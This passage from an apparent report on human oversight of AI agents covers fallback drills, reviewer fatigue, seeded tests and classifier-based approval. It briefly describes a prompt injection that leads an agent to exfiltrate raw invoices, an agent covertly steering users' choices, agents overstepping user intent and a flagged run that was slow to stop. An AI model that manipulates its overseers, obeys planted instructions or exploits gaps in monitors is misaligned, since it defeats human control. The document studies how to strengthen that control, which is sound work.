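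Banks already have to prepare for the loss of a supplier. DORA requires them to identify alternatives and to plan how they would move the service and its data elsewhere or bring them in-house. They must also "sufficiently" test their exit plans, which leaves much room for interpretation. In a guide to cloud outsourcing, the European Central Bank (2025) recommends that an exit plan list the main milestones, tasks and skills, with rough estimates of time and cost. Banks should check that they have the staff, walk through the tasks with them, and periodically test the most critical steps. Someone who didn't draft the plan should verify that it is feasible. *ECB publishes final guide on outsourcing cloud services* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the guide isn't legally binding.

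The ECB wants qualified staff to carry out at least an in-depth desktop review, which means examining the plan on paper. Such a review can find a missing step, but it won't show that a job takes twice as long as the plan assumes.

The system may stop without the institution choosing to stop it. EU regulators' first annual report on technology failures attributes a third of them to outside suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. The ECB warns that two cloud companies may share a data centre. Similarly, two suppliers of agents could depend on the same AI model.

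### Restoring a grid by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, the attackers used stolen passwords to reach the control systems. They locked the operators out of their workstations and opened breakers at at least 27 substations. They then wiped computers and overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even if they had recovered their workstations.

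The distributors switched to manual operation. Their substations still had Soviet-era hand controls, as E&E News reported, and crews drove out to find and reset the breakers. Lee and Conway, two of the investigators, put the restoration time at six hours in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* and credit operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. The distributors didn't get their automation back for almost a year.

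The distributors needed a plan for the six-hour outage and for the year that followed. Two months after the attack, they were still operating under constraints. A fallback exercise that ends when power is restored would miss most of that work.

The Ukrainian crews also had advantages that other utilities may lack. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is harder for a company spread across several states than for one in a small region. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities work out how many spare devices they need and arrange a second means of communication. They also suggest preparing to run the network as separate islands that crews can recover one at a time.

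### A fallback exercise for the fictional company

The exercise tests the fictional company's claim that it can run for 72 hours with all 20 agents off. The first step is to set the scope by deciding what counts as essential. All the figures are invented, and the switching time assumes that a crew has to drive to the substation.

| Work | Agents' actions per day | Essential | Staff time for each | Hours per day |
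|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 75 | 40 | 90 minutes | 60 |
| Payments | 1,800 | 200 | 6 minutes | 20 |
| Software changes | 125 | 10 | 60 minutes | 10 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **250** | | **90** |

If each person does 7.5 hours of productive work in a shift, the company needs 90 / 7.5 = 12 trained people every day. Its staff currently spend two hours a day approving agents' actions, so the team that oversees the agents is far too small to replace them.

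The other 1,750 actions each day wait, which creates a backlog of 5,250 after 72 hours. If the agents' rate caps allow 2,500 actions a day, they have room for 500 beyond the ordinary work, and clearing the full backlog takes 10.5 days. Some of the delayed actions will no longer be necessary, so the actual time would be shorter.

The backlog also limits how long the company can run without the system. If the company must clear any backlog within 14 days to avoid late-payment charges, it can't let more than 14 × 500 = 7,000 actions build up. It would reach that number after four days, one day longer than the 72 hours in its claim.

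Four days is enough for a repair but not for replacing a supplier. Doing all 2,000 actions by hand would take about 418 hours of work a day, which would require 56 people. If a new supplier needed three months to start, the company would have to find those people, abandon some of the work or turn the old agents back on. The ECB makes a related distinction between continuity measures, which keep a service going in the short term, and exit plans, which have to work in the long term.

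The next decision is how much notice to give. A complete surprise could be dangerous, but a month's warning would let the company bring in retired engineers who wouldn't be available in an emergency. The first exercise can have full notice. For later ones, the examiner could name the month, keep a copy of the ordinary rosters and announce the day 24 hours ahead.

The company should then withdraw authority in stages. It might switch off one payment agent for a day, then all the payment agents, then the switching agents in one district, and finally all 20 agents. Before each stage, the company and the examiner agree on a condition that will end the exercise, such as a home with medical equipment losing power. Staff who turn an agent back on when that condition is met have made the right decision, even though the company fails to support its fallback claim.

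During the exercise, the examiner uses records that the staff don't control to measure minutes without power, essential jobs completed, the age of the oldest urgent bill and the number of mistakes. Overtime matters too, because people can work 14-hour days for three days but not for a month. The examiner also confirms from the gateway, bank and equipment records that the agents were off.

Small errors in the plan can have large effects. Payments and software use 30 of the 90 hours of work available each day. If a switching job takes 108 minutes instead of 90, the remaining 60 hours are enough for only 33 switching jobs a day, and over three days the staff would miss 20 of the 120 essential jobs. Bad weather can have an even larger effect. If a storm triples the essential switching, the company needs 210 hours of work a day, or 28 people, even at 90 minutes a job. A successful exercise in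 a calm week therefore isn't evidence that the company could cope in a storm.

The last stage is the return to automation. Staff first record every line they switched and every bill they paid. Otherwise, an agent with old data might pay a bill twice or restore power to a line while a crew is working on it. The company then cancels any jobs that the agents had queued before the exercise, issues new warrants and restores authority in steps, beginning with advice only. After a real attack, it would also have to check the equipment. Michael Assante, one of the Ukraine investigators, told E&E News that operators might not know whether malicious software was still hidden in it.

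### Skills that fade

The 12 people in the plan have to stay good at work they rarely do. Lee and Conway's account suggests that manual skill was decisive in Ukraine, but they didn't measure how fast people lose it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during some colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they did without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Switching power lines is also a different skill. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experienced staff will keep their abilities without practice.

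Dependence can also grow while everyone's skill stays the same. Suppose the fictional company has 15 people trained for the fallback, three more than it needs. If the essential work grows by 20% in a year and two of those people leave, it will need at least 14.4 people and have 13. The company will have lost the practical power to revoke without anyone deciding to give it up. New York's regulators have cited growing dependency as a risk of utilities' use of AI.

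The 12 people could stay in practice by each doing four switching jobs a month by hand, which would take back only 48 of the agents' 2,250 monthly jobs, or about 2%. The examiner could also use the times and error rates on these manual jobs to track whether people's skills were declining between exercises.

### Work that people are too slow to do

Some people object to manual fallback as a safeguard because it is dangerous, or even impossible. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) say, for example, that people are physically too slow to balance electrical load within milliseconds or to stop one electrical failure from setting off others. They add that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, when an institution is most likely to need its fallback.

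Attacks have become faster too. Lee and Conway estimate that the 2015 attack took 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work, and that malicious software built for a second attack in 2016 could do the equivalent work in 45 seconds. Crews can restore a grid after such an attack, but they can't react fast enough to prevent the damage. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that it would be "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence.

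The objection is right about these fast functions, but when the company revokes an agent's authority, it can pass some of the agent's work to a simpler automatic system instead of to people. Protective relays, for example, can still cut off faulty lines in a fraction of a second when every agent is off. Sharma and Pursiainen cite technical guidance from the standards body ISO that covers non-AI safety functions of this kind for AI-controlled equipment.

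The simpler system will usually do less. It might keep the lines safe but waste energy, or disconnect more customers than an agent would. It also needs its own tests, and it must not depend on the agent's data or network connection.

The company can also narrow an agent's authority in steps. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four arrangements: a system that acts without routine human involvement, one that a person supervises and can override, one that needs a person's approval to proceed, and one in which people set the goals and limits. They think infrastructure may need to switch between these arrangements or use several at once. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no tests of how safely an operator can switch.

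On 5 November 2026, three cars from Waymo's driverless taxi service drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides for customers in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

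Waymo could do this because freeway driving can be separated from the rest of the service, and many passengers can take a slower route. The fictional company could prepare for similar steps by writing a separate warrant for each district and type of work. It could then limit a suspect switching agent to lines whose customers have a second source of supply, require an engineer to approve each operation, or restrict the agent to giving advice.

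Waymo's case also shows the risk of restoring a system's authority too soon. The freeway halt was Waymo's second of the year. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May. The new restriction lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The fictional company should likewise test a repaired agent on the situation that caused the withdrawal, with a person in control, before restoring the agent's authority.

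Some functions may have no acceptable fallback, because a simpler system can't do them and any reduction in the agent's authority would cause serious harm. The company can't in practice revoke authority over such a function, however fast its stop control is. It should list the function as an exception to its fallback claim. If it hasn't yet delegated the function, it should also keep it out of the agent's warrant until a fallback exists.

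## Showing that the people in charge really decide

The fictional company reserves 60 actions a day for human approval. Over a quarter, its log records 5,400 signed approvals and refusals. These show that a named person answered each request, but not that that person could have given the other answer or would have known when to give it.

Suppose the switching agent asks at 09:41 to open line 15 and an engineer has to respond. To make a real decision, she needs the authority to refuse, enough time to consider the request, evidence she can understand, and the competence to judge it. Her refusal must also take effect.

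A reviewer may have formal authority to refuse requests but not be free to use it. If her manager counts how many requests she clears, or blames her for every delay, she will learn to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends removing output targets for reviewers and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. Refusing is also easier when someone else can do the task by hand.

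Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that if a system finishes an action before a person can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. Oktenli proposes a fixed waiting period, after which the system abandons the action unless someone has authorised it. This suits most of the fictional company's requests, but not a request to disconnect a damaged line, because leaving it connected can be more dangerous.

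People deciding on an agent's request should have evidence from a source other than that agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. Reviewers also need the competence to use good evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers planted defects in agents' work, such as a program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants ran 35 extra checks that could have revealed the defect, but some still missed it. They did better in a second round, apparently because they targeted their checks better rather than checking more often.

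A refusal can fail because the software continues anyway, as happened in tests of stop controls, or because stopping takes too long. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run took another two and a half hours to end.

Many official policies assume that people can meet these conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 review in which Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally couldn't perform the functions the policies gave them. The research has gaps, since most of it consists of artificial tasks or conceptual argument, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

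### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user before running most commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with it in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

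The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. One person handling all 60 of the fictional company's daily requests would pass 50 every day.

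The testers added very little to the classifier. It let through 116 commands, of which they caught 6, or about 5%.

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests people engage more with questions large enough to have an opinion on. However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous plan.

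Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. In the same article, it announces that the classifier will replace manual approval by default on several plans, and reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The testers also weren't protecting their own code and had nothing to lose, so an engineer guarding a live system may do much better than 13.6%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

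Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. However, users had chosen which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and most of the fictional company's 60 reserved requests are for such changes. The experiment is therefore a good argument against asking people to approve routine commands, and a warning that their review of the reserved requests could also go badly, but it doesn't justify handing those requests to a classifier.

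### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied people reviewing real work. They followed 400 reviewers of open-source software, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 code changes written by AI agents, through 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. They split each reviewer's history in half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (Many reviews only leave comments, so the figures don't add up to 100%.)

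Comments on particular lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because queues were longer rather than because reviewers read more closely.

Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had become more lenient about everything by looking at reviews of human-written code in the same projects. Approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code went up. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so simpler submissions don't seem to explain the rise.

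Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence best, but they didn't directly measure the code's quality. Developers updated the agents during the period, and better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that they missed more defects. The fictional company could test this among its own staff by planting faults and checking whether reviewers still catch them.

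### Rules that postpone the decision

An institution might hope to reduce its reviewers' work by asking people to set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

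One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the 10 actions that an AI model referred to it, including all 7 excessive ones. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap with the first group was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

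The rules they chose explain this, because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which decided nothing in advance. People often said yes when the agent later asked, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she is exercising control.

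Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in that group. The study also covered one scripted day with no real money or data at stake, and its four broad categories may have made firm rules unattractive. Still, managers at the fictional company could easily make the same mistake by marking every difficult action in a warrant "ask a person" and leaving the reviewer to work out the policy.

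### Showing what an action will do

Reviewers may make better decisions if approval requests include the consequences of the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

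Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
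| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 points better than with the plain log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The consequence statement gave no advantage when the violation depended on several intermediate steps, with people approving 7 of 30 such requests on each screen.

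The volunteers were unpaid, and half the requests they reviewed were unsafe, a proportion real reviewers rarely face. The consequence statements were also all correct, whereas a working system would have to generate them. Hossain and colleagues separately tested software that generates such statements, and it missed 13 of 120 violations. A clearer display can also mislead people about their own performance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

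The fictional company's approval screen for line 15 should therefore show more than the line number and the 45 minutes. It could also show that this would be the street's sixth interruption of the day and link to the records of the other five so the engineer can check.

### How more requests can make people less safe

If reviewers miss things, sending them more requests looks like the cautious response. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how it can backfire. A reviewer catches every dangerous request up to a capacity of C requests. After that, each further request lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For the request numbered *n*, the chance is

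max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − C)).

Suppose C is 25 and the fictional company has one reviewer. Her average is 79% over 60 requests but 50% over 120. Suppose also that of every 10 dangerous actions the agents propose, 8 are among the 60 riskiest requests and 9 among the 120 riskiest, and that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions sent for review | Average chance of a catch | Dangerous actions caught |
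|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 60 requests | 8 of 10 | 79% | 6.3 |
| One reviewer, 120 requests | 9 of 10 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Two reviewers, 60 requests each | 9 of 10 | 79% | 7.1 |

When the number of requests doubles, the reviewer sees one more dangerous action but gets so tired that she catches about two fewer. Adding a second reviewer solves the problem but costs another salary.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through, 42%, when the system referred 64% of all actions to a person. Referring everything raised that to 57%. An attacker could exploit this weakness by hiding one malicious action behind dozens of harmless ones.

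These results follow from the shape of the curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. In the model, a reviewer starts out perfect and doesn't recover during breaks. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, which supports the direction of the curve, but they started at 17%, not 100%. The fictional company would have to measure its own reviewers' curve before choosing a daily limit.

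### What an approval rate can't show

The refusal rate is the easiest figure to report, but it doesn't show whether reviewers refuse the right requests. Suppose two reviewers each handle 5,400 requests, of which 162 are bad, and each approves 97%. One refuses exactly the 162 bad requests, while the other refuses 162 at random and catches about five of the bad ones.

An approval rate of 100% might mean that nobody was paying attention or that every request was good. The same ambiguity affects automated reviewers. OpenAI reports that its reviewing agent approves 99.1% of the actions referred to it, which shows how rarely it interrupts work but not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

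Overrides, in which a reviewer rejects the agent's recommendation, are just as hard to interpret. Fewer overrides could mean a better agent or a more passive reviewer. A quota would make the figure worthless, because reviewers would reject good recommendations to meet it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signals, such as whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A manager can use these to decide where to look, but to learn whether reviewers catch bad requests, she needs requests she already knows are bad.

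### Seeded tests

Other industries already use seeded tests. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. They found no published test of this kind for the people who work behind the AI monitors at leading AI companies. The fictional company could run one as follows:

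1. The examiner and one employee from outside the review team write the bad requests, each of which breaks a written rule. One might open a line that supplies a home with medical equipment, while another pays a supplier whose bank details changed the day before.
2. Before the quarter starts, they deposit an evidence commitment to the requests, the number of tests and the pass mark.
3. Software inserts the requests at random times, including the end of long shifts, and spreads them among the reviewers.
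4. The gateway refuses every seeded request, whatever the reviewer answers. The company checks this beforehand with a harmless request.
5. A refusal counts as a catch only if the reviewer's stated reason identifies the fault. Otherwise, someone who refused at random would earn some credit.
6. The company tells the reviewer the result soon afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could lead to a break, a change of task or more training.

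The requests have to break written rules because people disagree about what is risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, playing a different reviewer each time, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

If reviewers miss a share *m* of bad requests, the chance that they catch all of *n* seeded ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 tests, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if they catch all 59, the examiner can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Each miss raises the number of tests needed:

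| Tests missed | Tests needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Addition to 5,400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 124 | 2.3% |

The company has to choose the row in advance. If it kept adding tests until it got the result it wanted, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold. At two minutes each, 59 tests take about two hours a quarter, compared with 180 hours for the real requests.

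The fictional company's human-decision claim uses a less demanding test, which requires 90 catches out of 100. If a team catches exactly 90, the company can be 95% confident only that the team's miss rate is below about 16%. The company should report that limit with the result or adopt the stricter test.

A good result for the team can hide a weak reviewer. If six people share the 59 tests, each sees about 10, and 10 catches in a row show only that one person's miss rate is below 26%. Testing each person to the 5% standard would take 59 tests per person, or 354 in total, which is 6.6% of the requests. The company could instead combine each person's results over several quarters.

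The result also applies only to faults like the seeded ones. Reviewers who catch every altered bank account may still miss an unsafe combination of open lines. People who suspect a test may take more care than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in real work. The company should keep writing new kinds of fault and never plant them in a recognisable pattern.

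It also needs to check the refusals of genuine requests, because a reviewer who refused everything and gave plausible reasons would otherwise pass. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of measurement is workplace surveillance and that managers may later use the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to warn one another about the seeds. The company could reduce that risk by giving the examiner only the team's results and keeping individual results for training.

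Planting flaws in the approval queue shows nothing about bad actions that never reach it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all of an agent's activity and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the people. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity inside the leading AI companies.

### When a classifier gives the approval

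Some developers no longer ask people to approve most actions. OpenAI reports that sessions with its coding agent, Codex, stop for human approval about 200 times less often when a second agent reviews the requests. People disagree about whether such a system is still under human oversight.

Defenders of automated approval can argue that people still decide, but at a higher level, by approving the rules and dealing with the exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a classifier approves or blocks an agent's commands. Users can specify which services the classifier should trust, which kinds of action it should block and which exceptions it should make. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session,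 the software stops and refers the matter to a person. OpenAI calls its own version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's underlying permissions stay the same.

The tester study supports this view, at least for routine commands, because the classifier caught far more than the people did. People may also redirect their attention when they stop approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

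The opposing view is that authority has passed to another machine. The classifier has to judge whether the user's words cover a particular action, as well as apply rules. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to guess whether the user meant to allow that, while a user who reads the prompt can answer for herself.

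It is also unclear how far the users have approved the rules. Anthropic wrote the fixed instructions and more than 20 default rules, and users can start without writing any of their own. Yan's participants wrote rules and left most of the decisions open. There can also be too many exceptions for people to review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitors on Anthropic's internal agents flag about 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50 of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when agents interact.

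An institution could achieve what the first view describes, but it has to show that it has. The fictional company could give the manager who signed the rules a set of unfamiliar cases and compare her answers with the classifier's. If they often disagree, the classifier isn't carrying out her policy. The company could also plant exceptions to test whether difficult cases reach a person in time and whether that person decides them well. The classifier also needs its own warrant because it exercises delegated authority.

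The company shouldn't count a classifier's approvals as human decisions. If it wants people to decide fewer than 5,400 requests, it can shorten the reserved list before the quarter starts and explain why. The classifier could be allowed to refuse requests that stay on the list, but not to approve them. Reviewers would then see fewer requests and might be fresher for the difficult ones, although Anthropic's experiment didn't test people who saw only what a classifier had passed.

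## Having outsiders judge the evidence

The fictional company decides which matters to reserve for people, and without an outsider it would also evaluate its own results. Rules for checking automated trading systems have existed for more than a decade, and one expensive failure shows how much a trading firm's own reviews can miss.

### Trading rules and Knight Capital

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a rule for brokers that send orders to exchanges. The market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls that reject erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above pre-set financial limits. The broker must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The certificate is based on periodic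 testing, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

Knight Capital was a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the US stock market. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched that function on, so the eighth server began to run it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had retested the function afterward. The server therefore kept sending orders that the market had already filled.

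While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and eventually lost over $460 million.

Knight had several controls, but none worked at the point where orders left the router. Nothing compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the flow of orders. Staff had to watch the monitoring screen, which didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a router error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them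 too.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The SEC found that the review had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. Five months before the loss, the chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

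This case shows that a firm can complete its reviews and sign its certificate without examining its largest risk. It is only one case, and firms that caught a fault in review in time don't appear in enforcement orders.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains a rough equivalent for each of the fictional company's five claims:

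| Fictional company's claim | Nearest duty of an EU investment firm |
|---|---|
| **Warrant** | Set limits before deploying an algorithm, and be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order |
| **Record** | Reconcile its own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other partners |
| **Revocation** | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately (the "kill functionality") |
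| **Human decision** | Let an order past the firm's own limits only in exceptional cases, after risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it |
| **Fallback** | Be able to shut an algorithm down without disorderly trading, and test continuity arrangements every year |

The kill function covers only orders that the market hasn't yet executed. It could have stopped Knight's router from trading further, but it couldn't have undone the trades the router had already made.

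Each firm must also assess itself once a year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies. It must also test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets supervisor, published a non-binding briefing for national regulators that covers AI in trading. The law firm Linklaters reports that regulators should look at how firms consider their use of AI in the annual self-assessment.

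Both sets of rules leave the regular checking to the firm's own staff. At Knight, an outside consultant arrived only after the loss.

### Checking the design and checking the operation

A design check tests whether a control would prevent the harm if it worked as described, and an operating check tests whether it worked that way throughout a stated period. Auditors of service companies therefore issue two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months.

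Knight's reviewers confirmed that the controls on their list worked, but the list was inadequate. For example, Knight hadn't connected its $2 million limit to anything that could stop an order, so no amount of testing would have made the limit stop one. An examiner should therefore check the design first, starting from what could go wrong rather than from the controls the company already has. At the fictional company, she would ask how an agent could pay a false invoice before she looked at how the payment gateway works.

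The examiner needs records that cover the whole period as well as tests on particular days, because a good design can still fail in use. Suppose one of the fictional company's 8 gateways is well designed but loses contact with the network office for two hours every week. An examiner who visits at a random moment has only a 2 in 168 chance, or 1.2%, of arriving during a failure. The chance that at least one of 20 revocation drills at random times would fall during a failure is still only 21%. A log of every lease renewal over the quarter would show all 13 or so failures.

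An operating check also applies only to the version that was running. If the company replaces its gateway software in week six, five weeks of good results are evidence only about the old software, and the examiner has to repeat the design check on the new one.

### What an examiner needs

The SEC's terms for Knight's consultant are a useful model. Knight chose and paid the consultant, but SEC staff could reject the choice and had to receive a copy of the engagement letter within 14 days. Knight had to give the consultant access to its files, books, records and staff. SEC staff approved the deadline for the report, which the consultant had to send to them and to Knight at the same time. If Knight objected that a recommendation was too burdensome, it had to propose another way to achieve the same objective.

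An examiner's independence depends largely on who can appoint and dismiss her. A utility's regulator could take the SEC's role, so that the fictional company would need its approval to appoint or dismiss an examiner. A fixed term of several years would keep the company from replacing an examiner after one unfavorable report. She also shouldn't have designed or sold the gateways, since she would then be judging her own work.

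An examiner needs access to more than documents. Knight's written description of its controls omitted one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the months before. An examiner who read only the description wouldn't have known the desk existed. At the fictional company, the examiner should be able to send test requests through the gateways and get statements directly from the bank.

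The examiner may not have access to another organisation's systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared systems in which no single organisation does. If a contractor's agent prepares repair schedules for the fictional company, the company can't grant access to the contractor's records on its own, so the contract has to give the examiner a right to them.

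The examiner should also choose her own samples. Someone who checked three of Knight's eight servers at random would have had a 5 in 8 chance of missing the faulty one. When there are so few servers or gateways, she should check them all. When she samples payments, she should draw them from the bank's list, since the company's own log may have gaps.

Unannounced tests matter most for controls that staff can get ready in advance. If the network office knows that a drill will start at ten, someone will make sure that every gateway is connected by then.

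Finally, the examiner needs a duty to report failure to someone outside the management she is examining. Otherwise, the company could keep asking her to revise the report until she described the failure as only an "area for improvement". If a fault endangers people, she should tell the regulator the same day rather than wait for the quarterly report.

### Which laws reach an institution that uses agents

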